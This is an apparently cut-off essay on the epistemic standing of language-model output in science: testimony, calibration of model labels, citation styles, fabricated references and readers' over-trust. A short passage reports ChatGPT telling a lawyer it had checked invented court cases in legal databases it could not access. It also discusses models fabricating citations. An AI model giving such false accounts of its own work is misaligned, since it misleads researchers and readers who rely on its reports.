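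If two sources are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same question only 1% of the time. If both learned the same errors from the same text, they can both be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence that they are right. Similarly, dozens of citations made the invented Williamson article look well established.

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues compare deciding whether to trust a chatbot to a layperson's problem of choosing between disagreeing experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that laypeople look at an expert's track record, possible biases and standing among other experts. Chatbots' training data are undisclosed, which makes their biases hard to assess and the limits of their track record hard to see. Other experts cannot help much,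 because nobody understands a large model well enough to vouch for its answers in general. Heersmink and colleagues call chatbots "surrogate experts", which can direct people to what real experts have said but cannot testify themselves.

This shows that chatbots' accuracy is hard to recognise from outside, not that they are less accurate than the sources people already trust. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Craig's account of a good informant, who must be right and also give a sign of this that the inquirer can detect. A model that reliably marked which of its claims were guesses would provide such a sign. Developers could train for this, and it would answer much of Magnus's objection.

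### Reputation and follow-up questions

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) makes a case that depends less on accuracy. In it, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that an assertion is part of a continuing exchange. People who assert something stake some reputation on it, and others keep track of who was right about what. Listeners can question them, ask for examples, compare their account with someone else's and trace the claim to its source. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, it matters a great deal if both heard it from Eve. The person who made the claim also keeps thinking about it and may later correct it. According to Benson-Tilsen, model text as of 2025 has nobody behind it who can do any of this.

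The obvious reply is that models can answer questions. In the comments below the essay, one reader described giving GPT-5 a difficult scientific task and watching it write code, look things up and correct itself. The only thing it did not do was learn from the exchange, since nobody updated its weights. TsviBT answered that the investigations that matter are those that create new concepts. That standard seems too demanding for testimony, because a nurse's report of a patient's temperature is good testimony even though it creates no new concept.

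A better response is to ask how reliable a model's answers about its own statements are. The author of a trial report who is asked how she arrived at a number can remember the analysis or look it up. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether some court cases it had supplied were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases. As Magnus points out, it had no means of consulting any database. The reply read like an answer to the lawyer's question but had no connection with how ChatGPT had produced the cases.

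Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, reports a similar gap in chatbots' usual denial that they are conscious. She found that the standard wording of this denial was almost absent from the huge body of pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. She argues that a model's reports about itself count as evidence only if they meet two conditions from the theory of testimony: reference and causation. On a natural reading, the words must pick out the thing they describe, and that thing must have helped to produce them. "I checked the database" meets the second condition only if a search took place and the reply depends on it.

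Assistants that search can now meet it, and software can log the search so that the reader can see which query the assistant sent and which passage it found. This is an improvement on 2023. But it works because the reader can inspect the log and the passage, and then the passage is the better thing to cite.

Another commenter on TsviBT's essay compared a 2,000-digit number that disproves a well-known conjecture and is easy to check with a collection of first-person stories from Vietnam veterans. If a model wrote both, the number is as valuable as before, but the stories are worthless. Scientific papers also contain statements like those stories. "We followed 200 patients for six months" is worth believing only if somebody followed them. A model can phrase that sentence for the researchers who did the work, but the researchers are then the witnesses. A claim about what earlier trials found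 is in between, since checking it takes effort but does not depend on anyone's memory.

### A model statement in a published paper

A paper might include the sentence "According to a chatbot, Drug X halves relapse" and give the model's name, version and date. An ordinary citation in the same place would lead the reader to a fixed text and to authors with a publication history, an email address and an employer. The reader can ask how much of this the model provides.

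A model's track record is the easiest part to improve. More accurate models will have better track records, and testers can measure them. But an average score can mislead. Suppose a model is right about 98% of well-studied questions and 70% of obscure ones, and nine out of ten questions in a test are well studied. It will score about 95%, but a researcher who relies on that score when asking about an obscure drug will get a wrong answer three times in ten. Readers would need results by subject and by version, soon after each release. The academic literature is too slow to provide them. A permanent testing service could, but somebody would have to set one up and pay for it.

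A track record is informative only if the speaker stays the same. Heersmink and his co-authors asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1802 on one occasion and 1815 on another. In July it answered 1502, which is about right. People also change their minds, but a scientist who does so is still answerable for her earlier paper. More capable models do not solve this problem, and frequent updates make it worse. Developers, libraries or archives would have to preserve each version that a paper cites, along with its settings, so that others could ask it the same question years later. A library could do this itself if the developer has released the model's weights.

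Recent progress has helped most with questioning the model. When asked for the basis of its claim, a good assistant should now find the trial and might also show that relapse fell by a third, not by half. The author can then correct the sentence and cite the trial. If the assistant finds nothing, the reader has only its unsupported claim on a subject where a mistake could affect how doctors treat patients. Better models will succeed more often, but in those cases the assistant has acted as a surrogate expert in Heersmink's sense, and the testimony in the paper comes from the people who ran the trial.

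Sanctions are the hardest requirement for a model to meet. A journal can retract a scientist's paper, and her colleagues can stop believing her. Developers can retrain a model after a mistake, but that is more like repairing an instrument than holding someone to account. Butlin and Viebahn's test also requires that sanctions come from those who deal with the speaker, and a paper's readers cannot retrain the model. A model can produce an apology when they complain, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, give reasons to doubt that it can take responsibility or repair trust by doing so, as apologies are meant to.

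Sanctions matter even if Lackey is right that an assurance adds nothing to the hearer's evidence. People usually take more care when they expect to be penalized for mistakes, which is one reason human testimony is as reliable as it is. A model might become equally reliable without facing sanctions, but readers would then need evidence from tests, because they could not infer its reliability from the threat of a penalty.

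Several philosophers suggest that developers should answer for what their chatbots produce. Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user, not the computer. Freiman agrees that responsibility belongs to people and institutions but leaves open how to divide it among the many who contribute to a model. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that assigning responsibility to the owners does not close the responsibility gap, because when people speak, they take on commitments to one another. I can demand an explanation from a colleague who misinforms me, but a company that has never seen the sentence about Drug X cannot explain it in that way.

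Group testimony offers a partial answer to this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a report by the 47-member UN Population Commission. The report might combine three regional findings into one claim that no single member believed before reading it, but the commission still seems to testify to that claim. An organisation can therefore vouch for a statement that none of its staff had thought of. But members of the commission had gathered evidence for each part of the claim, and the commission chose to publish the result under its name. A developer whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day has not gathered evidence for any particular answer or chosen to publish it.

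A developer could do both for a narrower service. It might offer a tool that answers questions about drug trials from a fixed collection of papers, publish the tool's error rate, keep every version available, and promise to investigate complaints and issue public corrections. Authors could reasonably cite such a tool for some purposes, much as they cite reference works with unsigned entries. The testimony would then be the developer's, and readers would know to hold the developer responsible if Drug X turned out not to halve relapse.

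## Can model output be treated as data?

People may be able to learn from a language model's output without treating it as testimony, just as they learn from a thermometer reading. Researchers already use model output as data, either to study the model or to measure something else. Niimi's 100 references are evidence about GPT-4.1, and the false ones are as useful for this as the true ones. Zhao's team, by contrast, had GPT-4o-mini remove non-academic sources from their list of unmatched references because they wanted to learn about the references.

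Using model output to measure something outside the model requires more support than using it to study the model. A count of how often a model writes that Drug X halves relapse describes the model, but it is evidence about relapse only if the model's answers vary with trial results.

### Learning from a clock that runs fast

Someone who asks a friend to name the 39th US president and hears "Jimmy Carter" normally believes exactly what the friend said, whereas someone reading a thermometer has to turn the position of a pointer into a belief about the temperature. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) summarises the philosopher Ernest Sosa's two conditions for justified beliefs based on instruments. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and its user must have some reason to assume so, such as a run of good results or other people's advice.

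Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, since even an atomic clock deviates slightly from the ideal second. Iizuka replies that people who see 1:55:06 on a clock believe only that it is about five to two, so a small error does not make that belief false.

Iizuka also thinks that Sosa asked for the wrong property, and that an instrument needs to be stable, meaning that its output depends on the world in a constant way. Iizuka keeps a clock at home ten minutes fast, so when it shows 1:55, Iizuka knows that the time is about 1:45. Nobody could learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. On this view, the user must also have good grounds to believe the instrument is stable and must convert its readings correctly.

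Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by what the reader does with the output. A reader who takes it at face value treats the source as a testifier, and one who reinterprets it treats the source as an instrument. People can be instruments in this sense too. If a man sees all colours reversed and calls the sky yellow, a researcher who has studied him can learn that the sky is blue. Treating a person this way may be disrespectful, but there is less reason to worry about insulting a chatbot. A chatbot's millions of users can also tell one another about its quirks.

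This account avoids the dispute over whether chatbots can assert anything. But Iizuka's main example makes the method look easier than it is. ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, with Japanese words for losing a contest or a lawsuit. Iizuka learned the pattern and put in the right word, which Iizuka already knew. A researcher who wants to know how many abstracts report a benefit does not know the answer in advance, and so has to calibrate the model by comparing its output with trusted answers for some of the abstracts. The comparison must show how often the model is wrong and in which direction, and the model must behave the same way on the unchecked abstracts.

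### What researchers need to record

Other people can judge output as data only if they know how the researcher produced it. The record should contain:

- the exact version of the model, because one product name can cover several models
- the date of each run
- the full prompt, with any standing instructions and attached documents
- the settings, such as whether the model could search the web, and its temperature, which controls how often it picks a less likely token
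- the full output, before anyone shortens it or sorts it into categories
- the number of runs, including the ones the researcher discarded.

The last item matters because a researcher can try many prompts and report only the one that worked. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices can change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as identifying the political position of a text, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Where the reference labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination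 reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. Readers can hardly detect afterwards that a combination was chosen for its result, so Baumann and colleagues want researchers to register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can apply it to new documents, even with a complete record. The saved output is still evidence, much like old measurements from a telescope that no longer exists. A study of the model itself also becomes much less interesting, since retests have shown that many findings about models no longer hold after a few years.

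Silent updates, in which a developer changes a model without changing its name, can do more damage than withdrawal. If this happens halfway through a project, the researcher has used two models and may have calibrated only one. Researchers can limit the harm by processing documents in random order, so that both versions label a fair share of the checked and unchecked documents. They can also resubmit a fixed set of test documents every week and look for changes in the answers. Researchers can avoid both withdrawal and silent updates by running a model with published weights on their own computers.

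Model output also varies at random from one run to the next. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but does not always eliminate it. Researchers can measure the variation by repeating runs, but repetition cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### How citation manuals classify output

The three main American style manuals disagree about how to classify a chatbot's reply. In a passage that Downes quotes, the American Psychological Association (APA) used to reason that because "there is no person communicating", quoting ChatGPT is like sharing an algorithm's output, and it told writers to credit whoever made the algorithm. According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA*, a revision of 9 September 2025 lets writers cite a specific chat as well as the tool in general, with the developer still listed as the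 author. UBC Library explains that APA wants writers to cite the specific chat if it supplied ideas, content or information, and the tool in general if it only edited or translated.

The Modern Language Association (MLA) treats output as a text without an author. UPRM's *MLA 9th Edition Style Guide* puts the prompt, or a description of it, where the title would go, followed by the tool, version, company, date and link. An example from the MLA's guidance, reproduced by St. Charles Community College, begins with the title of a poem about an oak tree and lists the model as GPT-4o.

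The Chicago Manual of Style at first compared a chat with an email or a phone call because other people could not open a link to it, according to an earlier version of its advice at CSU Channel Islands. ChatGPT now lets users share chats, and the manual's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* has dropped the comparison. It says that naming the tool in the text is enough for most writing, and it offers a footnote with a shared link for research articles. According to Okanagan College, the manual's current edition still normally keeps chats out of the bibliography, much as it does personal communications.

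| Manual | Output is most like | Author | Model version | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA | A product of software | The developer | Optional | Not part of the reference |
| MLA | A text without an author | None | Included | In place of the title, or described |
| Chicago | A personal communication | None in a note; the developer in a bibliography | Expected, but missing from the current sample note | In the text or the note |

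APA's choice makes sense for a tool, just as authors name the maker of a statistics program. It works less well for a claim about Drug X, because a reference that begins with "OpenAI" suggests that the company endorses a sentence its staff have never seen. MLA's format avoids that suggestion and comes closest to a record of data. The comparison with a phone call is also not quite right, because a colleague can confirm what she said on the phone. A shared link is better evidence than her confirmation, but only while the link works.

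None of these formats has a place for the settings or the number of runs. They were designed to give credit and help readers find a source, so a researcher who uses output as data should describe it in the methods section and deposit the full output with the paper. APA's decision to make the model's name optional is hard to defend when output is used as data, because without the name readers can't tell which model produced it.

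### Correcting a model's labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 abstracts report a positive result. A model labels all of them and marks 62% as positive. If every label were correct, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 1 percentage point. To check the model, the researcher draws a separate random sample of 400 abstracts from the same source and has both the model and people label them. The model marks 240 as positive (60%) and the people mark 208 (52%). The model has 40 false positives and 8 false negatives.

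Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two sets of labels. The method uses the sample to estimate the model's average error and subtracts this from the result for the large collection:

p = M + (h − m)

The corrected estimate is M + (h − m), where M is the share of the large collection that the model marks as positive, m is the share of the sample that the model marks as positive, and h is the share of the sample that people mark as positive. With M = 62%, m = 60% and h = 52%, the estimate is 62 + (52 − 60) = 54%.

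The margin of error has two sources, because the sample gives only an estimate of the average error and the large collection is also finite:

margin = 1.96 × √(d/400 + v/10,000)

Each abstract in the sample is scored 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for agreement. The variance of these scores is d = 48/400 − 0.08² = 0.114. The variance of the model's labels in the large collection is v = 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The margin is about 3.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from the sample.

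| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 62% | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 52% | ±4.9 |
| Model labels, corrected | 54% | ±3.4 |

The uncorrected figure is precise but wrong. Its interval runs from 61% to 63%, while the corrected one runs from about 51% to 57%. Without a model, the researcher would need about 810 human labels to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one. Using the model therefore saves the researcher from labelling about 410 abstracts, but the sample of 400 human labels is still necessary.

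The model agreed with people on 352 of the 400 abstracts, an accuracy of 88%. Many papers would report that figure and use the labels uncorrected, but accuracy doesn't measure the direction of the errors. If the 48 errors had been 24 false positives and 24 false negatives, they would have cancelled out in the total, and the model's 62% would have needed no correction.

### When the correction works

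The method is valid however good or bad the model is, though a poor model makes the margin wider. The checked abstracts must come from the same population as the rest, so a new field needs its own sample. Suppose the researcher applies the eight-point correction to another field, where only 20% of abstracts are positive. With the same error rates on positive and negative abstracts, the model would mark about 36% of them as positive, and subtracting eight points would give 28% instead of 20%.

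The model must also be independent of the checked sample. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) trained and corrected a model on the same house-price data. Its errors looked smaller than they were, and the margins came out too narrow. A researcher who keeps rewriting a prompt until it does well on the 400 abstracts risks the same mistake, and should tune the prompt on other abstracts.

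Later work has improved the method and corrected some of the claims about it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that reduces the model's influence if its labels are only loosely related to the human ones. The weight in this example is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 53.5%, give or take 3.2 points. They wrote that the result would always improve on human labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that this fails for small samples. The researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels, and an error in the weight can cost more than the model's labels contribute. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones must exceed

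1/√(n − 2)

where n is the number of human labels. This is 0.24 for 20 labels and only 0.05 for 400. The correlation in the example is 0.77, so the researcher has nothing to worry about, but someone with 20 labels and a mediocre model might do better to ignore the model.

The basic idea is much older than language models. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians published the same formula for an average in 1976, as the original paper had partly acknowledged. Researchers can therefore draw on decades of advice about whom to sample. Mozer also discusses models whose errors differ between groups. If a model overcounts positive abstracts in surgery but not in psychiatry, one overall correction would distort a comparison of the two fields, so each field would need its own checks.

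*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels a study needs. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each category, instead of only its top choice, can make a material difference. The label is the same whether the model gives it a probability of 51% or 99%, and the correction can use that difference.

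Few researchers seem to do any of this. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested models as labellers in social science or gave advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommended models, 48 did not address validation. In their own experiments, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. Most errors were missed effects. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the type of task explained more of the variation in risk than the model's accuracy did. Prompt wording explained less than 1% on average, although a researcher can still choose the wording that gives the most convenient result.

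In their experiments, two methods closely related to prediction-powered inference also brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Effects are missed because the correction widens the margin of error. In the example of the abstracts, a researcher would notice a difference of 3 points between two collections with a margin of 1 point, but might not with a margin of 3.4 points. The smaller margin was never justified, however, so the correction mostly removes false confidence. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them.

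### Models in place of survey respondents

Good survey responses are increasingly difficult to obtain, as Song and colleagues note, and some researchers ask models to answer in people's place. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and record its answer to a survey question. These answers can show which opinions the model associates with nurses or with Ohio. If researchers use them to measure what nurses in Ohio think, the answers need the same checks as the labels for the abstracts. Those checks are harder to carry out here because they require asking nurses for their opinions, whereas anyone can reread an abstract.

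A pollster could apply the same correction by simulating 10,000 people from a list and interviewing 400 people drawn from it at random. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. If the simulated and real answers correlate at 0.3, the simulation is worth about 40 extra interviews. In the abstracts example, where the correlation was 0.77, the model's labels were worth more than 500 extra human labels under the weighted method. A person's age, job and home state are much weaker evidence of their opinion than an abstract is of its own results, so I expect the gain on most survey questions to be nearer the lower figure.

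People can also refuse to be interviewed, a problem that the checked abstracts do not have. If those who refuse hold different opinions, the 400 are no longer a random sample. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a true answer depends on the answer itself, every method they tested gives biased results, including using human answers alone. A simulation cannot correct this bias because the pollster has no answers from the missing people to compare it with.

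Without any interviews, the pollster can't estimate the error. Past surveys offer some guidance, but their published results may have been in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce them more accurately than it would predict new ones. Its accuracy on old questions could therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on questions about last month's events, for which a quick substitute for a poll would be most useful.

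### Does prose have an error rate?

The main objection to treating model output as data is that most of it is prose. The model answered the same question about each of the 10,000 abstracts, so we can ask how often it was wrong. A paragraph about Drug X might answer five different questions once each: the size of a trial, the length of follow-up, the fall in relapse, a mechanism and a reference. A model may be nearly always right about mechanisms but often wrong about follow-up. Even among labelling tasks, Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology.

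One answer is that researchers can split the prose into claims, check a random sample and report the share that fails. Jin and colleagues did much the same when they measured how often cited articles support a model's claims. Such a rate is useful for comparing two models or deciding how much checking a batch of reports needs. It is little help in judging any particular sentence, and a wrong page number counts the same as a wrong dose unless the researchers weight the errors.

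Another reply is that readers can filter out the false claims. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. If a chatbot's claims are true with probability a, and a reader sorts true claims from false ones correctly with probability b, then the probability that a claim the reader accepts is true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 60% and b = 90%, this is about 93%, so a good filter can make up for a poor source. But Iizuka points out that nobody knows how good readers' filters are for chatbots. If a reader can do no better than chance on a claim (b = 50%), the filter adds nothing and the result stays at 60%. Invented references and dropped qualifications are hard to notice without looking up the source, so b may be close to 50% for many of the claims that matter most in a paper.

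Another difference between labels and prose, which neither reply addresses, is that knowing the size of the error is enough to correct a result based on labels but not a piece of prose. The researcher with the abstracts can subtract eight points, just as the owner of the fast clock can subtract ten minutes. But a reader who knows that a tenth of the sentences in a report are false still doesn't know which ones they are or what should replace them. arXiv's rule that authors should report AI tools as they would report an instrument is therefore much better suited to a model that labels abstracts than to one that drafts an introduction.

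Researchers can often avoid the problem by asking the model for answers to a fixed question instead of prose. For example, they could have it answer the same question about each of 500 trials, such as whether relapse fell by at least a third within six months, instead of summarizing the evidence on relapse. People would then answer that question for a random sample of the trials. The results would be less pleasant to read than a summary, but researchers could estimate the model's error rate by comparing its answers with the human ones.

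## Is model output an unverified draft until a person vouches for it?

Researchers can correct a model's labels once they have measured its errors, but they have to check its prose one claim at a time. Most journals and archives leave that work to authors. Their rules rest on the view that model output has no standing of its own, but becomes as good as anything else an author writes once the author checks it and signs the paper. arXiv, for example, holds authors responsible "irrespective of how the contents were generated", as Dietterich wrote in a post that FlowingData (2026) reproduces.

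Treating all of a model's output as a draft is a sensible precaution even when the model is usually right, provided somebody checks it. If only three of a chatbot's 100 statements about drug trials are false, a paper may still depend on one of those three.

### Checking and signing

Suppose a model writes that Drug X cuts relapse by a third over six months. A researcher opens the trial report and confirms the figure, the period and the kind of patient. She now has grounds for the claim, whether or not she publishes it. If she signs a paper that contains the sentence, readers also know whom to ask about it and whom to blame if it is wrong. A colleague who signs without opening the report is answerable in the same way, but the signature adds no support for the claim.

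Readers see an author's signature and have to infer that the author checked the work, which is a safe inference only if people who sign have usually checked. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 valid responses. Among the authors surveyed, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly. The survey is small, but respondents are unlikely to have exaggerated their own carelessness.

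Some authors take responsibility for a paper while openly declining to claim that a person has independently checked every statement in it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits AI systems that answer questions, and its author used Claude to help with the analysis and drafting. In the disclosure statement, the author takes responsibility for the final manuscript but warns readers not to assume that every statement has had independent human sign-off. Software had compared each published number with the stored results, but no independent person had yet done so. This disclosure is much more useful than publishers' stock sentences because it tells readers which kind of checking is missing.

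### What one fabricated citation implies about the rest of a paper

arXiv bans authors on the reasoning that if they clearly did not check a model's output, nobody can trust anything in the paper. For fabricated citations, this takes two steps: from the citation to a lack of checking, and from a lack of checking to the rest of the paper.

Some assumed numbers show how strong the first step can be. Suppose that authors leave 1,000 of 10,000 manuscripts unchecked, and that a fabricated citation appears in 30% of those and in 0.5% of the rest. That makes 300 unchecked manuscripts with a fabricated citation and 45 checked ones. An editor who finds such a citation can conclude that the manuscript is unchecked with a probability of

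300 / (300 + 45) = 87%

The editor would have said 10% before finding it. Suppose better models cut the 30% to 1%, while authors remain just as careless as before.

| | Unchecked, with a fabricated citation | Checked, with a fabricated citation | Probability that a manuscript with one is unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 300 of 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 | 87% |
| Better models | 10 of 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 | 18% |

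There are still 1,000 unchecked manuscripts, but 990 of them now have no fabricated citation to give them away.

The probability falls to 18% only if the 45 stays the same. If better models reduced that number by the same factor of 30, the probability would remain 87%. But models don't cause all invalid references. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.89% of papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT. Using 0.89% instead of 0.5% lowers the 87% to 79% and the 18% to 11%.

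This warning already seems to be fading. Reviewers who audited machine-written papers by hand for *ScientistCrew* (2026), a study of AI agents that write papers, found no errors in the 51 references they checked across four papers, one error in 559 numbers, and five faulty claims among 150. The faulty claims typically stated a result for more methods or settings than the study had tested. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and concluded that these tools almost never invent references, although they do cite real papers for claims the papers do not support. An author who uses such a tool can therefore submit a paper without reading it and still have no invented references in it.

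The second step is weaker. The NeurIPS board responded to the fabricated citations in its 2025 papers by saying that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, replied that authors who leave no time to check a model's citations either don't understand its errors or don't prioritize getting the facts right, and that machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to know about those errors.

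Hullman's own example counts against this. Shortly before a deadline, a friend gave a model the full, correct citations for a paper and asked it to fix their formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper, listing the friend and some renowned researchers as its authors. This shows that the friend did not check the final list, but it is hardly evidence that they never checked the experiments.

The evidence on whether reference errors cluster within papers is mixed. They did in İlter's sample, where one of the two papers with the most fabricated references also had the most references with wrong details, and the other had the most partial matches. But the fabricated citations that Zhao and colleagues estimated were spread thinly across many papers. Neither study looked for errors in data or analysis, where arXiv's conclusion matters most. For now, a fabricated citation is a good reason to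 ask the authors for evidence rather than take their word, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong.

*Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) reports a dispute over fabricated citations. The biologist David Sanders calls them an "easy screening mechanism" for careless work. The economist Jim Miller compares them to a minor speeding offence and expects them to disappear within a few years or even months. If they do, editors will lose this way of finding careless authors. The obvious alternative is to look for real papers cited for claims they do not contain, which Miller considers a much worse fault, but editors would have to read the sources to find them.

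### Who should pay for the checking

Miller also objects that checking every citation costs too much, since some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. Checking can take longer than generating the text. In Xu's study, sixteen people took about a month to check 2,530 references by hand, or about 160 each, though these were difficult cases that software had failed to match. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The other 54% kept at least three-quarters of the time they saved, either because their tasks were easy to check or because they checked too little.

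If authors don't check model output, the work falls to readers, who need more time to do it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. An author who spends five hours checking a paper saves 45 hours overall if 100 readers would otherwise have spent half an hour each. Most readers will not check at all and will believe the errors. An author can also delete a sentence that would take too much work to check.

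Peer reviewers cannot make up for authors who do not check model output. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers produce *k* times as many manuscripts and reviewers have no more time, the reviewing time per manuscript falls to 1/*k* of what it was. Reviewers already miss most errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the faults that researchers had planted in manuscripts.

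Software may reduce the time a person spends checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. This is a serious gap because dropping a qualification is one of the most common ways models distort a source. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could use up much of the time saved. Running more models also helps less if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

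### Fluent text and overconfident readers

Even authors who read a model's text may miss its errors. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI tool almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

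In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. When people earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they consulted the AI slightly less, and the share of correct answers among those with access rose to 17%. That was still about half the share among people who had the same incentive but no AI. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and no money was at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the time.

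In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the AI's advice was right. Correct advice raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 15. In an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism. A cash bonus with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42% and helped more than ten-cent stakes did, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a somewhat larger difference on questions where the model had low confidence, with 77% of participants adopting its suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

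These participants were answering quiz questions for small sums. A pharmacologist who signs a claim about relapse knows more about the subject and has more to lose, so she will probably do better. But the bonuses reduced the participants' over-trust without removing it, and a researcher checking her fortieth paragraph of the day may not be much more alert than they were.

Checking a draft against its sources is a better remedy than judging whether its sentences seem right. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some of a chatbot's answers came with random citations. These did not increase trust when people checked them, as the answers were trusted about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73). But only 42.1% of the participants who saw citations checked even one. An author who has read a draft through and found it convincing has therefore not checked it in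 the sense the rules require.

### Co-authors who sign unchecked work

Researchers have always signed work that they did not check themselves. The physicists Hardwig describes relied on colleagues who had the evidence, but there may be nobody who has the evidence for a paragraph written by a model. This difference may justify demanding more of people who use a chatbot.

Co-authors can keep dividing the labour if one of them checks what the model wrote. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to help write *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*. Their declaration states that the lead author reviewed all the AI-assisted material and that all eight authors take full responsibility. The other seven may have signed text they did not check, but readers know who checked it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, recommends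 going further and stating who verified each indispensable step of the analysis. It adds that a clear text does not by itself show that any person understands or endorses the claims.

### Could anyone who has checked a text write a better one?

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Benson-Tilsen rejects even output that a person has checked. Benson-Tilsen argues that there is little reason to post generated text that contains nothing surprising. If the text does contain something surprising, a poster who has not investigated it does not know it is correct, and one who has investigated it thoroughly "obviously can write something much better and more interesting".

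Expecting authors to write their own text makes more sense for essays, whose readers want to know how somebody thinks, than for a clinical trial's methods section, whose readers mainly need to know what dose the patients received and how the researchers measured relapse. The researchers who ran the trial can check a generated description against the protocol line by line, and writing it themselves would not make it more accurate.

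Many researchers also know their subject much better than they know English. A commenter on Hullman's post who often reviews draft proposals points out a problem with this defence. A model's English may be too complex for the author to verify, and the commenter had seen some almost hilarious errors survive the author's best efforts. Such an author has grounds for the finding but not for the English sentence that reports it. Depositing the original text with the translation would let others compare them.

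The essay's stronger point is that putting an argument into words forces authors to think of new things and arrange them clearly, while a finished paragraph lets them skip that work. This matters most in discussion sections, where authors decide how far their results reach, and Holzwarth and colleagues found the most signs of AI in those sections. The essay concedes that its objection weakens as authors change more of the text, so an author who rewrites a generated discussion after working through the argument has answered much of it.

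### Showing readers what somebody checked

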